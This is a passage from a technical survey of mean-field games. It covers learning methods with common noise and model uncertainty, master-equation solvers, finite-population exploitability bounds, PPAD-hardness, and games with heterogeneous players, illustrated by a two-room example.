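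If μ₀ is known, the policy and the shocks so far determine the current distribution, so players could observe the shocks instead. Wu and colleagues give their network both the distribution and the full history of shocks, with zeros for future shocks. A table of histories can become too large, since 30 shocks with two possible values each have about a billion histories, and the history alone is not enough if μ₀ is unknown. Observing the current distribution avoids both problems, though a player may also need the latest shock to predict the next one.

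Their experiments with common noise include a beach game in which the bar may close partway through without warning, and a linear-quadratic game in which a shared current pushes the players along. In the second game, the learned populations followed the current instead of spending effort to resist it, as the theory predicts, and fictitious play and mirror descent converged at about the same speed. Wu and colleagues think this is because the shared current helps fix the population's path, which leaves less for the policies to learn.

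Uncertainty about the transition probabilities has a similar effect. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, study players who know only a set of possible transition probabilities and prepare for the worst case. In the two-room game, suppose that between 0% and 20% of the players land in a random room after each period. If 80% start in L and nobody moves voluntarily, the share in L next period can be anywhere from 74% to 80%. The players know the initial distribution and each other's policies, but they cannot predict the flow. Liang and colleagues therefore let strategies depend on a player's state and on the distribution that actually occurs. A player's value V(s, μ) is the worst case, over the allowed transition probabilities, of today's reward plus the discounted value at the next state and distribution. It has the same two inputs as the master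 value function.

Liang and colleagues describe policies that observe the population as relatively rare in the literature, and in November 2026 Guo and Laurière still restricted their framework to policies that depend only on a player's own state.

### Learning the solution instead of the policy

*Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games* instead trains a network to map a game's data to its equilibrium. The method combines the network with Picard iteration, which solves the backward and forward equations in turn until their solutions agree.

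Picard iteration is a form of repeated best response, which never converges in the two-room game, so this approach suits games in which the iteration does converge. The network's output is also a plan for one known initial distribution, and it doesn't react to surprises. To react, players could run the network again at every step, with the current distribution as the new initial distribution and the time left as an extra input, and follow only the first step of each plan. The existence proof for master policies uses this construction, which needs the same consistency between plans here.

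Firoozi, Kratsios and Yang (2025), in *Simultaneously Solving Infinitely Many LQ Mean Field Games In Hilbert Spaces*, vary the dynamics and costs of a linear-quadratic game instead of its initial distribution. Their networks take these as input and return the equilibrium strategy. The paper provides guarantees that the deep reinforcement-learning methods lack. The equilibrium changes at a bounded rate when the dynamics and costs change slightly, networks with a similar bound can approximate it, and the number of example games needed for a given accuracy is finite and computable. These guarantees are possible because the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic.

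One can also solve the master equation directly. *Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control* (2021) applies the Deep Galerkin Method to the equation for finitely many states. A neural network represents the value U(t, s, μ). Training samples random times, states and distributions, and adjusts the network to reduce its squared errors in the equation and the final condition at those points. This does not require simulating a population from a particular initial distribution. *Deep Backward and Galerkin Methods for the Finite State Master Equation* (2024) develops this approach alongside one that works backward from the final time.

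These methods need a known model, while the reinforcement-learning methods can learn from simulated experience. With finitely many states the distribution is a histogram, but *Recent Developments in Machine Learning Methods for Stochastic Control and Games* (2023) notes that the equation is still high-dimensional when there are many states. The methods also look for a smooth solution, which a game with several equilibria may not have. In the two-state game where players want to join the majority, U jumps at the even split, and a network that satisfies the equation at randomly chosen points on both sides could still have the jump in the wrong place.

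## Finite populations: what a mean-field equilibrium guarantees for N players

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it is nearly an equilibrium for N players. Chance and each player's own weight of 1/N shift the population's distribution slightly from the predicted flow, so a player may gain by deviating.

The classical guarantee is that this gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) credits Huang, Malhamé and Caines with proving this in 2006 for a general class of continuous-time games.

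### Where the 1/√N comes from

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, give a version with explicit constants for finitely many states and T periods. They assume the starting states are independent draws from μ₀, and rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the population distribution. All N players use the mean-field equilibrium policy. The proof has three steps.

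1. The crowd stays near the predicted flow. At time 0, the expected L1 distance between the players' actual distribution and μ₀ is at most 1.25 · |S|/√N, where |S| is the number of states. Every later period adds a new chance error of at most the same size and multiplies the existing error by at most some factor λ. At time t the expected distance is therefore at most (1 + λ + … + λᵗ) · 1.25 · |S|/√N.
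2. The equilibrium policy earns nearly what the mean-field game predicts, because a small change in the crowd changes rewards only slightly.
3. The same holds for any policy that a single deviating player might use, though here the errors in the player's own transitions also add up over time.

No deviation is profitable in the infinite population, so with N players a deviation can gain at most the sum of the errors in steps 2 and 3. This bound scales as T³/√N if λ is 1 and as T² · λᵀ/√N if λ is larger. If the policy is only an approximate equilibrium, with mean-field exploitability δ, the bound increases by 2δ.

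The bound can be much larger than the actual exploitability. In the two-room game with m = 0.8 and 100 players, the three steps give a bound of roughly 0.08. A player in L who stays expects 60.4 players in that room, including themselves, and loses 0.604. A player who moves expects 40.6 players in R and loses 0.606. Staying is better by 0.002, and the equilibrium policy moves a quarter of the 80% who start in L, so the actual exploitability is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0004. The exploitability falls like 1/N because losses are proportional to the crowd, so random variation in how full the rooms are cancels on average.

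Random fluctuations in the players' distribution don't cancel if the penalty has a kink. Suppose that 60% of the players are in L on average, that moving carries no penalty, and that the only penalty for being in L is the amount by which L's share exceeds 60%. In an infinite population this penalty is zero, so staying put is an equilibrium. With 100 players placed independently, L is over the limit about half of the time and the average penalty is about 0.02, which a player can avoid by leaving. With 10,000 players the average penalty is about 0.002. The gain from leaving therefore shrinks like 1/√N in this game.

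### The draw is a small change of initial distribution

The 0.0004 figure is calculated on the assumption that the deviating player can't see how many players started in each room. When N players' starting rooms are drawn from μ₀, the resulting distribution rarely matches μ₀ exactly, so players using the equilibrium policy for μ₀ nearly always start from a slightly different distribution. The time-0 error in step 1 is the same kind of distance as the one in the earlier transfer bound.

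With 100 players and m = 0.8, the standard deviation of the share in L is 0.04. If the draw is one standard deviation above the mean, 84% start in L. The policy moves a quarter of them, leaving 63% of all players there. Staying then costs 0.63 and moving costs 0.57, so the exploitability is 0.63 × 0.06, or about 0.038.

| Players | Standard deviation of the starting share | Exploitability if the draw is one standard deviation high | Average over all draws, if the deviator sees the draw | Exploitability if the deviator doesn't see the draw |
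|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.0036 | 0.0019 | 0.000004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00036 | 0.00019 | 0.00000004 |

The third and fourth columns omit the randomness in who moves, which averages out in this game because losses are linear. They also omit the deviator's own weight. Including it would lower the 0.038 to about 0.035.

A deviator therefore gains much more from seeing the draw than from the rest of the finite-population error. A population-dependent policy removes most of this advantage. In the two-room game, if the draw puts 84% of the players in L, the master policy would move 28.6% of them out. Its exploitability from that draw would be about 0.001, all of it due to each player's own weight in the population.

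### Long horizons

Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which the number of players needed grows exponentially with the horizon, as the factor λᵀ in the bound allows.

Half of the players are expected to start in a room called Left and half in Right. Each round lasts two periods. In each round, players choose A or B, which affects only their reward. If the share of players in Left is x, each player goes to Left for the next round with probability 0.5 + 8(x − 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1, and otherwise to Right. In an infinite population, x stays exactly 0.5.

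The main part of the reward for A is the share of the population in the player's own room divided by the share in the fuller room. For B, it is the share in the other room divided by the same number. When the rooms are equally full, this part is the same for both actions, and a small extra reward for the less popular action makes an even mixture of A and B the only equilibrium.

With finitely many players, randomness in the initial draw upsets the balance between the rooms. Among a million players, the initial share in Left is typically off by about 0.0005. This error grows to 0.004 in the second round, 0.032 in the third and 0.256 in the fourth, and by the fifth round everyone is in the same room. With a billion players, this takes about one round longer. Once everyone is together, A earns 1 and B earns 0, so players who follow the equilibrium mixture earn 1/2 on average, while a player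 who always chooses A earns 1.

The theorem shows that either N is at least a constant times 2ᵀ or every player's exploitability is at least a constant times T. The game's transitions and rewards are Lipschitz, with constants 8 and 2, so Lipschitz continuity alone doesn't prevent this.

This bound is a worst case, and it depends on transitions that amplify small differences, as in the epidemic example earlier. If the crowd doesn't affect transitions, as in the two-room game, players who use a population-blind policy move independently of one another. Their states at any time are then N independent draws from the predicted distribution, so errors don't build up and the bound grows only in proportion to T.

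The finite game is also easy to play well. Yardim and colleagues remark that a different policy has small exploitability per period when T is large. Judging by the rewards, that policy is probably to choose A every time. The mean-field calculation does not find this policy because it assumes an even split is permanent, when the split is unstable. Players who could see the shares in the two rooms would know to choose A as soon as the split became uneven.

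For stationary equilibria with a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). If the population's dynamics never move two distributions further apart under any policy, a player's gain from deviating is at most proportional to (1 − γ)⁻³/√N. With γ = 0.9, (1 − γ)⁻³ is 1,000, so the bound is weak until N is in the millions.

Without that condition, the rate can be worse. For any γ above about 0.71, there are games in which the exploitability is at least proportional to N to the power −log₂(1/γ). When γ is 0.9, the exponent is −0.15, so reducing this lower bound to a tenth takes about 4 million times as many players, instead of the 100 times needed at the 1/√N rate. When γ is 0.99, halving the bound takes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many.

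### Computing the equilibrium can be as hard as in a small game

Letting N go to infinity removes the number of players from the calculation, but its size still depends on the number of states and actions. Yardim and colleagues show that without extra structure, finding a mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game, so a polynomial-time algorithm probably doesn't exist.

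In the easiest case to follow, any two-player game can be written as a mean-field game with two periods, transitions that do not depend on the population distribution, and rewards that are linear in it. Half of the population starts in a state for player 1 and half in a state for player 2. In the first period, each person picks one of their player's strategies and moves to a state that represents it. In the second, they receive that strategy's expected payoff against the strategies chosen by the other half. The share of each half that picks a strategy corresponds to the probability that the player uses it, so an equilibrium of the mean-field game gives a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

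In that case the permitted exploitability is part of the input, so the result doesn't rule out an algorithm that is fast when the required accuracy is low. The linear-programming method described earlier solves games of this type exactly, so the result also implies that the number of linear programs it needs can't be polynomial in general unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time.

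If rewards may also use products, quotients, maxima and minima of the shares, the problem is PPAD-complete even when the permitted exploitability is a fixed constant divided by the number of states. This still holds with two periods and crowd-independent transitions. The rewards in these constructions need not be monotone, so the results don't conflict with the earlier convergence guarantee for fictitious play.

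Stationary games can be hard even when no player optimises. Finding a distribution that stays approximately constant under a fixed policy is PPAD-complete when transitions can depend on the population distribution through the same arithmetic operations. The proof encodes a circuit with feedback as a population. Each gate has a state, players move between these states and a common base state, and the flow into a gate's state depends on the shares of players in the states of its inputs. A constant distribution therefore gives every gate a consistent value, and finding such values is a known PPAD-complete problem. Many algorithms for stationary games assume that the population update is a contraction, which excludes these cases.

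### From N players back to the mean field

The guarantees so far go from the infinite population to the finite one. Cheng and Jaimungal prove bounds in both directions. Their players can be risk-averse, and they don't assume a unique equilibrium. An approximate mean-field equilibrium with exploitability ε gives N players policies that each have exploitability at most ε plus a small error. Conversely, if N players have a small average exploitability, the mean-field flow constructed from their behaviour has exploitability at most that average plus a small error.

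The converse means that the mean-field game doesn't miss approximate equilibria of the large finite game. The result requires policies that respond to the other players symmetrically and continuously, so that swapping two of them changes nothing and a small change in the crowd changes behaviour only a little. Cheng and Jaimungal give an example in which the result fails without these conditions.

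In the two-state majority game, only one of the three mean-field equilibria is the limit of exact N-player equilibria. The other two can still be approximate equilibria when N is large, because a player gains little by deviating alone while the rest of the population behaves as predicted.

### Players who differ

All of these results assume that the players face the same rewards and transitions. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, drop that assumption. They divide N different players into groups, replace each group by identical players, and solve a mean-field game with one population per group. If everyone then uses their group's policy, the average exploitability in the original game is at most the sum of three terms:

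- the average exploitability of the policies in the mean-field game
- an error from the finite size of the groups
- an error from the differences between players within a group.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, and that policies don't change abruptly between nearby states. With finitely many states and actions, the finite-size error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of players. With continuous states and actions, it can shrink much more slowly. If states and actions together have four dimensions, it takes 10,000 times as many players to cut the bound to a tenth.

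Players in smaller groups are more alike, but smaller groups are noisier. Suppose the cost of moving in the two-room game varies from 0.1 to 0.3 across players. If they form a single group with a cost of 0.2, that cost differs from players' actual costs by up to 0.1. Two equal groups with costs of 0.15 and 0.25 halve this maximum difference but raise the bound on the finite-size error by about 40%. Cont and Hu choose the groups by minimising the total bound. For very large populations, this is closely related to K-means clustering, a standard method for grouping data points around their averages.

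The bound uses a root-mean-square average over players for differences in rewards, so a few players with unusual rewards weaken it only a little. For differences in transitions it uses the largest discrepancy of any player, so one player who moves very differently can make the bound useless.

Cont and Hu also avoid the error from the initial draw. Their mean-field game starts from the players' actual initial states instead of the distribution that produced them. If 84 of 100 players start in L, the calculation starts from m = 0.84, and 28.6% of those 84 move. This requires knowing the actual starting states and solving the game again for every new set of them.

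### Average guarantees and guarantees for every player

Cont and Hu stress that a small average exploitability is a weaker condition than the usual definition of an approximate equilibrium, which limits how much every player can gain by changing strategy. With 10,000 players, the average can be 0.001 even if ten of them could each gain 1.

The bound of Yardim and colleagues holds for each player, but it averages over that player's random starting state. A player who has already landed in a rare state may gain much more. If a share c of the population starts in some state, an average gain of ε allows a gain of up to ε/c there. In the earlier two-room example with 1% of players in R, those players could gain exactly this maximum.

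Djete and Touzi prove that the most any player can gain by deviating, from any initial state, goes uniformly to zero as N grows. They note that this is no stronger than earlier results when the state space is compact, which includes games with finitely many states. With finitely many states, c stays fixed while ε shrinks, so ε/c also goes to zero. The new guarantee matters when states are unbounded, such as positions on an infinite line or levels of wealth.

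In that case, a single player can matter however large the population is. If 10,000 players react to their average position, one player at position 10,000 shifts that average by 1, while a player at position 100 shifts it by 0.01. Djete and Touzi's guarantee covers every initial state if the dynamics are Lipschitz in a distance that caps how much any one player's displacement can count. Under the more usual Wasserstein condition, it covers players who start within Nᵟ of the centre, where δ is any number below 1/p and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. For p = 1 and δ = 0.5, that is a distance of 100 among 10,000 players and 1,000 among a million, so the guarantee covers any given starting point once N is large enough.

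The uniform result assumes an exact mean-field equilibrium. In the one-period model, players' next states depend on a distribution that includes those same next states, so the dependence must also be weak enough (a Lipschitz factor below 1) for the equation to have a solution. The initial states need not be independent, as long as the distribution of initial states and actions converges to the assumed one. In continuous time, the result also requires that the initial states are independent, that players control their drift but not the noise, and that the drift is bounded and Lipschitz in the state and the distribution. Both theorems establish convergence but not its rate, so neither gives the population size needed for a particular accuracy.
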